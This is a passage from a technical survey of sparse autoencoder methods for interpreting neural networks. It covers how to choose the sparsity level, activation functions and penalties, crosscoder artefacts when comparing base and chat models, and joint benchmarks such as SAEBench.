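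The errors at a low L0 follow the correlations in the data, so SAEs trained with different seeds should make much the same errors. Good agreement between seeds at a low *k* therefore doesn't show that the latents are correct. The errors at a high L0 are arbitrary and should differ from seed to seed, which would help explain why so few latents recurred at *k* = 256 when Lim and colleagues compared seeds on Pythia-70m.

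An SAE recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. In the experiment with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, and the SAE learned the correct features. Another SAE started at 2 and rose to 11, but many of its latents were still wrong when training ended. Starting high is therefore safer when adjusting L0 during training.

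Recovering the features may not require knowing the true L0 exactly. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an SAE trained on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one with four active latents and one with eight. The SAE still mixed features when the two errors had equal weight, but it recovered all 20 features when the eight-latent error had 20 times the weight, even though neither four nor eight was the true L0. The paper's explanation is that each level prevents the kind of error the other causes. This result comes from a single toy model.

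### Measuring overlap between latents

For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap. They take the cosine between every pair of the dictionary's *M* decoder directions, ignore its sign, and average:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

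Suppose a dictionary has five latents for five features at right angles to one another. If each latent matches its feature, *c*<sub>dec</sub> is zero. If four of them each have a cosine of 0.3 with the fifth because they contain some of its feature, they also have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with one another. This raises *c*<sub>dec</sub>, the average over all ten pairs, to 0.17. Negative mixing raises it too, because the average uses absolute values.

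On the data with 50 features, *c*<sub>dec</sub> was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap.

They also tried an SAE with only 25 latents. Such an SAE should learn mainly the 25 most common features, and an average input contains 7.6 of those. *c*<sub>dec</sub> was lowest at an L0 near 7.6. The latents were also cleanest there, though they still contained parts of features that the dictionary had no room for. So the correct L0 depends on the dictionary's width, and it must also depend on the text, since some texts will activate more features per token than others. A value found for one dictionary is therefore only a starting point for another.

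A dictionary can have a low *c*<sub>dec</sub> without being correct. In a language model, the true directions for related features, such as two programming languages, may well overlap. A dictionary that represents both correctly would then have a higher *c*<sub>dec</sub> than one that omits either. The measure is most useful for comparing dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same vectors.

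### An elbow near 200

To apply the measure to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile and three seeds at each L0. In both models, *c*<sub>dec</sub> rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. It had a clear minimum on Llama, but on Gemma it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above this bend, or "elbow", with its minimum somewhere in that range.

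The SAEs also did best on sparse probing at around the same sparsity level. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents. This benchmark used 16 latents and had over 100 tasks.

On layer 12 of Gemma, *c*<sub>dec</sub> was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, which also degraded much less at a high L0. Most of the published SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

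How far we can trust this result depends partly on how reliable sparse probing is. Chanin (2026) later examined it and other common tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks was the most reliable test he tried. When he shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, its sparse probing score stayed at 0.881, because the classifiers use only the latents' activations. Sparse probing therefore tests the encoder, while *c*<sub>dec</sub> measures only the decoder. Their agreement near 200 is more impressive because the two calculations don't have to agree.

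But the test is too coarse to determine the best L0 precisely. A random SAE with the same L0 scored 0.745, so much of the score doesn't depend on what the SAE has learned. When Chanin compared four very similar SAEs using classifiers with 16 latents, a different SAE scored highest for each of three training seeds. Probing can show that an L0 of 10 is much worse than 200, but probably not that 200 is better than 250.

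Probing may also favour a high L0. A latent that is weakly active on many tokens without its feature gives false alarms, but a classifier can learn to ignore weak activations. On artificial data, Chanin found that probing scores mostly tracked whether the decoder directions were right, and less whether the latents were active at the right times. As L0 rose, the directions stayed good, while accuracy in detecting features usually peaked and then declined. The best L0 for finding directions could therefore be higher than the best L0 for treating any active latent as a sign that its feature is present.

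Measurements at higher L0 values are also harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma onto the decoder directions and plotted the distribution. If latents mix parts of many features, a typical activation vector should have sizeable positive and negative projections onto them, making the distribution wide. It was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750, it was narrower still around zero but had an extra hump at projections above 10.

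They suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single L0 would be right for the whole dictionary, even on one layer and one kind of text.

### Whether a network has a true L0

All of the toy models assume that a network has a fixed list of features and that one can count how many are present. Smith doubts that this is true of real networks. If a network has no such list, it has no true L0, and the elbow shows only where the latents begin to overlap much more.

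Even with a definite set of possible inputs, the number of active features can depend on what we call a feature. The coloured shapes have an L0 of 2 in the dictionary of six and 1 in the dictionary of nine. An L0 of 1 is too low only if colour and shape are the real features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their main SAEs as many latents as there were features, or fewer, which left little room for latents that represent combinations of features, but dictionaries for language models may well have room for them.

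It can also be unclear how weak a feature can be and still count. A reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked about networks with almost infinitely many features of declining importance. The reply was that, hopefully, only a small number would be active on any one input. If instead most inputs contain a few strong features and many weak ones, an L0 of 50 might cover the strong ones and an L0 of 200 some of the weak ones too. Leaving out the weak features would still encourage mixing, as the two-feature calculation shows, but less strongly, because a weak feature adds less to the error.

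The evidence from language models doesn't settle this, but it shows that very low levels produce latents that work badly as detectors. Such latents are a poor basis for claims about a network, whether or not true features exist.

### How wide the acceptable range is

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a harder artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some appear only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and others never appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

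In one study, researchers varied L0 from 15 to 45 for five SAE designs, with five seeds at each level. No SAE recovered the features perfectly at any level, but they describe an L0 of 25 as good for most of the designs. As L0 rose, the latents were active on more of the inputs that contained their features (higher recall), but a smaller share of their activations was correct (lower precision). They note that studies of language models have found the same pattern.

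Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a feature is present on 100 tokens.

| | Tokens where the latent is active | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower L0 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% |
| Higher L0 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% |

The usual combined score, F1, is about 0.71 for the first latent and 0.72 for the second. But the first is better for finding clear examples of the feature, and the second is better when it's important not to miss cases. This trade-off is between misses and false alarms, not between sparsity and reconstruction.

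Few other researchers seem to have tested the claim about a correct L0. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a partial test, with results for four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench at *k* = 20 and *k* = 100. It finds the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any learned direction, then averages over the features. All four designs scored higher at *k* = 100, with TopK rising from 0.644 to 0.825 and BatchTopK from 0.322 to 0.489. Since 100 is about three times the true L0 and 20 is below it, a level above the true L0 is not always worse than one below it by this measure.

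This result counts against any simple rule that too high an L0 is worse than too low, and it fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that too low may be worse. It doesn't rule out a best level in between, because the test included no level between 20 and 100. The test also covered only directions, which Chanin found hold up better at high L0 than the timing of activations does.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the description length proposed by Ayonrinde and colleagues can't be used to choose L0 either, because it requires dictionaries with equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed width generally changes the error. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize *c*<sub>dec</sub>, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

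For now, the practical method is to train SAEs at several sparsity levels and look for the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using *c*<sub>dec</sub> mainly to rule out clearly wrong levels, and combining it with a test such as sparse probing where one is available. On Gemma, this leaves levels from about 200 up to a limit that depends on the activation function and on how much false alarms matter.

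### The five tests applied to the sparsity level

Dictionaries with different L0 values can describe the same vectors, so they all pass the same-target test. Their results on the other tests depend on how far the sparsity level is from the elbow.

| Level | Repeatable | Accurate | Translatable | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the elbow | Probably, because the errors follow the data | No, latents mix correlated features | Partly, correlations predict what gets mixed | Only for reconstruction with very few latents |
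| Near the elbow | Needs several seeds at each level | Usually the best available | Probably, as a difference in misses and false alarms | Yes, if both kinds of mistake matter |
| Far above the elbow | Doubtful, because many dictionaries fit | Some latents yes, others no | Poorly, the errors have no clear pattern | Only if reconstruction matters most |

Two sparsity levels near the elbow can therefore both be viewpoints, as long as dictionaries trained at the two levels differ more than dictionaries trained with different seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used several seeds on the language models but don't report how many latents the seeds had in common. An L0 of 200 is about 9% of the dimensions in Gemma's vectors, while the *k* = 256 at which seeds almost stopped agreeing on Pythia-70m was half of its dimensions. The poor agreement on Pythia-70m is therefore no reason to expect poor agreement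 on Gemma at 200, but somebody would have to measure it.

People can't read 200 latents for every token, which is the usual reason given for training at a much lower L0. They can instead train an SAE near the elbow and look at only the 20 most active latents on each token, which shortens the list without changing the directions. The reconstruction from those 20 would probably be worse than that of an SAE trained at an L0 of 20, just as the correct dictionary had a higher error than the trained one when both could use only five latents. That error matters little to a reader who wants to know which features are strongest. An SAE trained at 20 is better only for someone who needs both a very short list and a good reconstruction from it, and who doesn't claim that each latent is a single feature.

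## Choosing the activation function and penalty

Researchers usually compare activation functions by reconstruction error at a given L0. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the function also limits which concepts a single latent can pick out.

### The regions a latent can cover

Hindupur and colleagues describe an activation function as a projection. It takes the list of pre-activations *v* and returns the closest list in some constraint set *S*:

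$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For ReLU, *S* contains every list without negative numbers. In the toy SAE, input A had pre-activations (3, 1.2, 0.4, −1), and the closest list in *S* is (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0). For TopK, *S* contains every list with at most *k* positive numbers and zeros elsewhere. With *k* = 1, the closest list is (3, 0, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 1.2² + 0.4² + 1² = 2.6. Keeping the 1.2 instead of the 3 would give a squared distance of 10.16. JumpReLU combines two projections. With θ = 1, it applies ReLU to *v* − 1, which gives (2, 0.2, 0, 0), and then a step function adds the 1 back to the latents that are still active, which gives (3, 1.2, 0, 0).

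The activation function helps determine each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors that make the latent active. A ReLU latent is active wherever *w* · *x* + *b* is positive, so its receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent's receptive field is also a half-space, because the threshold only moves the boundary. Either kind of latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

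A TopK latent is active when its pre-activation is among the *k* largest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents. Leaving biases aside, doubling *x* doubles every pre-activation without changing their order. The receptive field therefore consists of wedges that start at the origin and widen outwards, which suits concepts that differ in direction. Because TopK gives every input the same number of latents, it also works best if all concepts have the same intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which examples of a concept vary.

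Real concepts probably don't all meet these conditions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that truth has a single direction in some language models, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane and refusal involves several directions.

### A dictionary based on distance

To show what happens when the conditions fail, Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures distance instead of direction. Each latent has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and its pre-activation is the negative squared distance from *x* to that point, times a learned scale. The constraint set is all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. If the scaled squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the distances are 0, 1.5 and 2, only the first latent is active. Each latent is therefore active only near its prototype,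 and the number of active latents can vary.

The first test of SpaDE against ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK used six round clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, which lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer clusters. The ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but at most 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. All four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors, so the usual comparison of those errors would not have shown the difference.

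Geometry explains only part of the low score. Suppose the inner cluster is at (1, 0) and its outer neighbours are at (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6). The half-plane where 0.87*x* + 0.5*y* is above 0.43 contains the inner cluster and only one other cluster. A latent with that receptive field would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of about 0.67. The reported score may be lower because training didn't find this half-plane, or because Hindupur and colleagues averaged over the five best latents.

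The next test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. With *k* = 32, for example, TopK could describe the three lowest-dimensional clusters well but not the other two. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters. BatchTopK wasn't in the comparison, but it can also vary the number of latents per input, so it should be less affected.

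The same weaknesses appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and checked whether SAE latents matched the parts of speech. TopK needed a different *k* for each part of speech to get the error below 5%. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than SpaDE, whose best latents scored 1. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged SpaDE, because it reused penalty settings from the artificial clusters, while the other SAEs got the best result from a range of settings. On DINOv2, with ten classes of photographs and only 200 latents, SpaDE scored highest in every class and perfectly in four.

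SpaDE was built for the two properties that these tests examine, so its success is stronger evidence that the properties matter than that SpaDE is the best choice. Hindupur and colleagues say much the same. The concepts in their tests were also mutually exclusive, whereas superposition involves many features present together. On the coloured shapes, SpaDE's penalty would favour the dictionary of nine, because the penalty increases with the distance between an input and its active prototypes, and a prototype at each of the nine combinations makes that distance zero. If the network handles colour and shape separately, SpaDE would hide this.

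### A viewpoint or a hypothesis

A single latent in a ReLU SAE can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else in the network's geometry. This may not hold for a given concept, and if it doesn't, more training won't help. In this respect, an activation function is more like a hypothesis about the network than a viewpoint on it, and it is a mistake to conclude that the network lacks such a concept because a ReLU dictionary has no latent that matches it.

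But the hypothesis is only about single latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a group of ReLU latents can separate a concept under a weaker condition. If an input counts as belonging to the concept only when every latent in the group is active, the group can separate the concept as long as no other data lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains it.

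The inner cluster at (1, 0) meets this condition. One latent can cover the half-plane where 0.87*x* + 0.5*y* is above 0.43, and another the half-plane where 0.87*x* − 0.5*y* is above 0.43. Each half-plane also contains one outer cluster, different for each, so only the inner cluster activates both latents. A person who reads the latents one at a time would find two muddled concepts, even though together they represent one clear concept.

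Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in trained SAEs. For a concept surrounded by others, combining seven ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887, and combining three TopK latents raised it from 0.441 to 0.958. In one ReLU dictionary, combining three latents raised F1 from 0.475 to 0.996 for a concept that a single latent could have separated. So the best single latent can score low because the dictionary was learned poorly, even when the geometry suits the activation function.

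The next test used 15 concepts from real data: ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for reviews. With ReLU, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best using several latents together. When latents from both functions were compared, 12 of the 15 scored best using a single TopK latent. Other latents help shape a TopK latent's receptive field, so one TopK latent can capture a concept that would take several ReLU latents.

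A low F1 can also mean that the network divides inputs differently from the person who labelled them. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter. That latent matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" near the start of a token.

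The shape of receptive fields can even suggest a hierarchy that doesn't exist. In artificial data without categories and subcategories, Zhang and colleagues took the latents that were active on every example of a concept and found the region where all of them were active. For concepts near the centre, this region covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out. The regions for the outer concepts covered only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. We'd expect this from half-spaces, since a half-space that includes points at distance 1 in some direction also includes points at distance 3 in that direction. Someone comparing these latents could conclude that the inner concept is a general category and the outer one a special case, which would be false from any viewpoint.

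### Curved structures

Some concepts don't fit half-spaces or wedges well because their examples lie along a curve or a curved surface. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial spheres, doughnuts and other shapes, and described three kinds of result, which depend on how many directions the SAE uses for each reconstruction. In "shattering", each point on the shape has its own latent. In "compact capture", a few latents serve as coordinates for the whole shape. In "dilution", each latent covers part of the shape and the parts overlap.

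Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle. With *k* = 1, seven latents, one pointing at each day, reconstruct every day perfectly. With *k* = 2, four latents pointing up, down, left and right are enough. The seven latents are easy to name, but their names don't show that the days form a circle. The four latents can describe any point on the circle, though a person wouldn't recognise "up" or "left" as meaningful. Both dictionaries use TopK, so changing *k* and the width can matter as much as changing the activation function.

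In real networks, Goodfire mostly found dilution. For example, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and they cover opposite ends of a curve that represents temperature. Each description is correct but incomplete, because neither latent shows that the network represents temperature as a continuous quantity. Goodfire therefore groups latents by when they are active and examines the space each group spans. This method has uncovered several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B.

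For curved concepts, then, the choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK matters less than whether one interprets latents singly or in groups.

### How the penalty shrinks activations

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, connect each activation function to a penalty. They treat the encoder as one step of a standard method for finding a sparse description, in which the activations *z* are a compromise between staying close to the pre-activations *u* and keeping a penalty *R* low:

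$$z = \arg\min_{z} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - u \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

Mathematicians call this the proximal operator of the penalty. When activations can't be negative, three penalties give the familiar functions. The last column shows the result for input A.

| What costs something | Resulting function | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of activation (L1), λ = 0.5 | Subtract λ, then apply ReLU | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) |
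| Each active latent (L0), λ = 0.5 | JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ) = 1 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| Nothing up to *k* = 1 active latents, more not allowed | TopK | (3, 0, 0, 0) |

The first row shows L1 shrinkage. Under an L1 penalty, reducing an activation slightly below its unpenalized value always lowers the loss, because the penalty falls in proportion to the reduction while the error grows only with its square. Every surviving activation therefore ends up λ too low. (Without the factor of ½ in the formula, it would be λ/2.) The strongest activation loses 17% of its value, the next loses 42%, and the weakest disappears. An ordinary ReLU has no λ in its formula, but training can produce the same subtraction by lowering the encoder's biases.

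Raising λ leaves fewer latents active, but it also worsens shrinkage, so the activations further understate how strongly each feature is present. Shrinkage probably contributed to the low explained variance of the ReLU dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. JumpReLU avoids the problem because the penalty for an active latent is the same however strongly it activates.

### A price or a limit

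The L0 penalty also explains how JumpReLU can settle near the true L0 without having that number specified in advance. Leaving out a feature of strength *a* adds *a*²/2 to the loss, and representing it adds λ, so the latent should be active whenever *a* is above √(2λ). Suppose that every real feature has a strength of at least 1 and every false alarm is below 0.2. Any λ between 0.02 and 0.5 then puts the threshold between the two groups, so the same latents stay active across a 25-fold range of penalties.

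An L1 penalty leaves the same latents active for any λ between 0.2 and 1, but when λ is near 1 it shrinks the weakest features almost to zero. With TopK or BatchTopK, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly and may set it too high.

JumpReLU has this advantage only if there is a gap in strength between real features and false alarms. If a network has features of every strength, changing λ changes which ones count, and so changes L0. A λ that is too high also leaves out real features, which brings back the mixing caused by a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU degraded much less than BatchTopK at high L0 on Gemma, but that doesn't prove it had reached a true L0.

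After training, BatchTopK is very similar to JumpReLU, because its threshold is fixed and each latent's receptive field is a half-space, as in JumpReLU. But JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, so it can keep weak activations from a reliable latent and discard them from a noisy one. BatchTopK is more convenient for reaching a particular L0, because finding the right λ for JumpReLU can take several runs. JumpReLU's step also has no useful slope, so training has to approximate one, and the width of that approximation is another setting to choose. Hindupur and colleagues used a width ten times larger for DINOv2 than for their artificial clusters.

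### The ban on negative activations

All the penalties in the table forbid negative activations. Zhu and colleagues think this splits a concept with two opposite ends, such as male and female, into separate latents. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* activations furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In one of their examples, a single latent activates positively on "man" and negatively on "woman".

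They compared the methods by steering language models to refuse harmful requests. A good method should raise the score on HarmBench, a safety test, without lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These are the results for layer 18 of Qwen3-4B:

| | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 |
| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 |
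| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 |

The last method, which produced the refusal direction, needs labelled examples, but AbsTopK did about as well without them. AbsTopK beat the other SAEs by only two or three points on HarmBench and about one on MMLU, though it also did better than them at another layer and on Gemma 2 2B. It usually had lower reconstruction error too, but Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by hand-adjusting its threshold, which may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage.

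AbsTopK allows negative activations, but a TopK dictionary of twice the width can give exactly the same reconstruction with the same number of active latents. To build it, we replace each AbsTopK latent with two TopK latents that have opposite encoder rows, biases and decoder directions. A comparison at equal width therefore favours AbsTopK.

AbsTopK adds the assumption that a latent's positive and negative activations represent opposite ends of one concept. That seems right for "man" and "woman", and it may be right for harmful and harmless requests, but it would be wrong for a feature whose opposite the network doesn't represent. An AbsTopK latent with a clear meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative is polysemantic, though it saves space by using one latent for two features.

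### Latents that seem unique to a chat model

The clearest error caused by a penalty comes from crosscoders that compare two models. Researchers use them to find out which concepts chat training adds to a base model. Each latent has one activation *f<sub>j</sub>* and two decoder directions, one for each model instead of one for each layer. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, researchers have taken the latent to be "chat-only". Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this inference often fails when the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty:

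$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\right)$$

One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. If the penalty shortens each by 0.5, as in the table of penalties, the chat vector keeps a length of 2.5 and the base vector shrinks to zero. The latent then looks chat-only, although the concept is present in both models.

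The other cause, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, is that the L1 penalty doesn't favour shared latents over separate ones. Suppose a concept has length 2 in both models. One shared latent with an activation of 1 has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with the same activation on the same inputs, also have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into two latents that each appear unique to one model, without increasing the penalty. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so the split would use two of the allowed places instead of one. It also doesn't directly penalise the length of the decoder directions, which removes the pressure towards shrinkage.

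Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, many more than the BatchTopK crosscoder. To check the chat-only latents, they measured how well each one's chat direction, suitably scaled, could explain the base model's vectors. They did this separately for the part of those vectors that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A concept hidden by shrinkage should appear in the missed part, and one hidden by decoupling should appear in the reconstructed part.

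Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, to match the number of chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder. However strict they made the check, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents passed.

An intervention confirmed the difference between the BatchTopK and L1 crosscoders. Researchers ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 latents by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction. They then added the chat contributions of the top or bottom half to the base model's vectors, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and compared the output with the real chat model's. For BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output on the first few tokens of a reply, and the bottom half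 closed only 6%. For L1, the top half did the same as the bottom half or worse.

Yet the two crosscoders captured the difference between the models equally well overall. With all latents in use, each closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over full replies. The L1 crosscoder therefore describes the two models together adequately, but its sorting of concepts into "chat-only" and "shared" is an artefact. L1 crosscoders trained independently by other researchers showed similar artefacts, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error.

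Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret, such as one for users who state something false and another for questions about the model's own feelings. But Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training added these concepts or led the model to use old ones in new situations. Both crosscoders also failed to reconstruct much of the difference between the models.

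### The five tests applied to the activation function

Every function can describe the same vectors, so all of them pass the same-target test.

| Function | Repeatable | Accurate | Translatable | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | More than the others | Understates strengths; false "chat-only" latents in crosscoders | Yes, shrinkage is predictable | Only if repeatability matters most |
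| JumpReLU | More than TopK at similar reconstruction | Single latents fail for surrounded concepts | Very close to BatchTopK | Yes |
| BatchTopK | About the same as TopK | Same limit as JumpReLU, with far fewer crosscoder artefacts than L1 | Very close to JumpReLU | Yes, if one needs a set L0 |
| TopK | Less than JumpReLU | Poor for concepts with more dimensions than *k* | Partly, through groups of latents | Yes, for detection with single latents |
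| AbsTopK | Unknown | Doubtful if a feature has no real opposite | Exactly, into TopK of twice the width | Possibly, for steering |
| SpaDE | Unknown | Good for separate clusters, untested where concepts overlap | Unclear, since it uses points instead of directions | Yes, for separate clusters |

TopK and JumpReLU are the best candidates for activation functions that give a dictionary different viewpoints on a network. A single TopK latent can isolate a concept that would take several JumpReLU latents, while JumpReLU can use more latents for a concept that varies in more directions. The shapes of their receptive fields explain both differences. Confirming that these are differences of viewpoint would still require comparing the two functions at the same L0 with several seeds.

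The case for ReLU with an L1 penalty is much weaker. JumpReLU latents can activate on the same half-spaces without shrinking the activations, so the main remaining reason to choose L1 is that its latents recur more reliably across seeds.

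## Judging a disagreement when several settings differ

Outside controlled experiments, two dictionaries rarely differ only in their activation function. Dictionaries from different published suites usually differ in width, training text and L0 as well. The effect of one setting often depends on the others, so verdicts on the individual settings can't simply be added up.

### A third latent for two features

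In the two-feature example for a low L0, *f*<sub>1</sub> was present alone on 20% of inputs, *f*<sub>0</sub> alone on 10%, and both on 10%. There were two latents, and at most one could be active on each input. Tilting the latent for *f*<sub>1</sub> lowered the average error to 0.059. Tilting the latent for *f*<sub>0</sub> instead, by about 32 degrees, lowers it to 0.038, which is the lowest possible with two latents.

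Adding a third latent that points halfway between the two features lets the error fall to zero. On inputs with both features, this composite latent reconstructs the vector perfectly on its own, with an activation of √2. The other two latents are no longer needed for those inputs, so they can point exactly along their features.

| | At most one active latent | At most two active latents |
|---|---|---|
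| Two latents | One feature and a mixture, error 0.038 | Both features, error 0 |
| Three latents | Both features and a composite, error 0 | Both features and a spare latent, error 0 |

Extra width turns a mixture into a composite when the limit is one, but has no effect when the limit is two. Whether an experiment shows that width matters therefore depends on a setting that the experimenter may not have thought about.

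The extra latent also doesn't fully make up for the low limit. *f*<sub>1</sub> is present on 30% of inputs, but its own latent is active on only 20%, because the composite replaces it on the other 10%. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal this, since three of the four dictionaries have no error. Matching by decoder direction could also miss it, because the composite has a cosine of 0.707 with each feature, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, and so could pass as a copy of either.

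### The right L0 moves with width and data

If a network has a definite list of features, we can calculate the right L0 for a dictionary by adding up the share of tokens on which each feature in that list is present.

Suppose a narrow dictionary covers 100 common features, each present on 20% of tokens in any text. A wide one also covers 1,000 rare features, each present on 1% of tokens in web text and 3% in medical text.

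| Right L0 | Web text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dictionary | 20 | 20 |
| Wide dictionary | 30 | 50 |

Changing the text changes the right L0 only for the wide dictionary. On medical text, the right L0 is 20 for the narrow dictionary and 50 for the wide one. If an experimenter compares the two on that text with L0 fixed at 20, the wide dictionary will probably mix correlated features, and the experimenter might blame its width for damage that the low L0 caused. Fixing L0 at 50 would put the narrow dictionary at a disadvantage instead.

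Fixing the penalty doesn't avoid the problem, since L0 can still change with width, as it did in the GPT-2 experiments by Leask and colleagues. Another option is to train each width at its own elbow, which deliberately changes two settings. This suits someone who wants the best description each width can give. A fixed L0 is better for someone who can read only 20 latents per token at any width.

### Benchmarks that vary settings together

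The largest joint comparison is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). It covers seven SAE designs, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 from about 20 to 1,000. Each SAE is trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia 160M. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in this grid, one for each combination of design, width, network and six sparsity levels.

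Several of the results are interactions between settings:

| What changes | Result in one case | Result in another |
|---|---|---|
| Width increases | Absorption gets worse in six designs | It gets only slightly worse with Matryoshka |
| Design changes | Reconstruction differs clearly at an L0 below 100 | Most designs are similar at an L0 of 100–500 |
| L0 increases | Matryoshka leads on five of eight measures at 40–200 | It often has no lead above 200 |

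Even the advice to use a wider dictionary depends on the design. Karvonen and colleagues found that more width generally improved reconstruction and automatic interpretation scores but, in most designs, made it harder to isolate a concept. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their measures. That range is below the elbow of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, partly because a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to understand.

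The grid has no repeated seeds and doesn't vary the training text. SAEs of every width trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones used more computing power.

Some of the benchmark's measures are also questionable. Spurious correlation removal, for example, tests whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues found that this score fell with width for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Chanin audited the measure and found that the score could fall as an SAE trained for longer. This happened to both of his BatchTopK SAEs even when the test deleted only ten latents. The opposite effects of width on this score are therefore weak evidence, though his audit didn't cover the absorption measure.

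Chanin also compared two groups of four SAEs. The SAEs in the first group differed in both design and L0, and the benchmark's measures ranked them fairly consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.44. The SAEs in the second group were slight variants of one design, and the correlation was only 0.08. Changing several settings at once may make a difference easier to detect but make it harder to tell which setting caused it.

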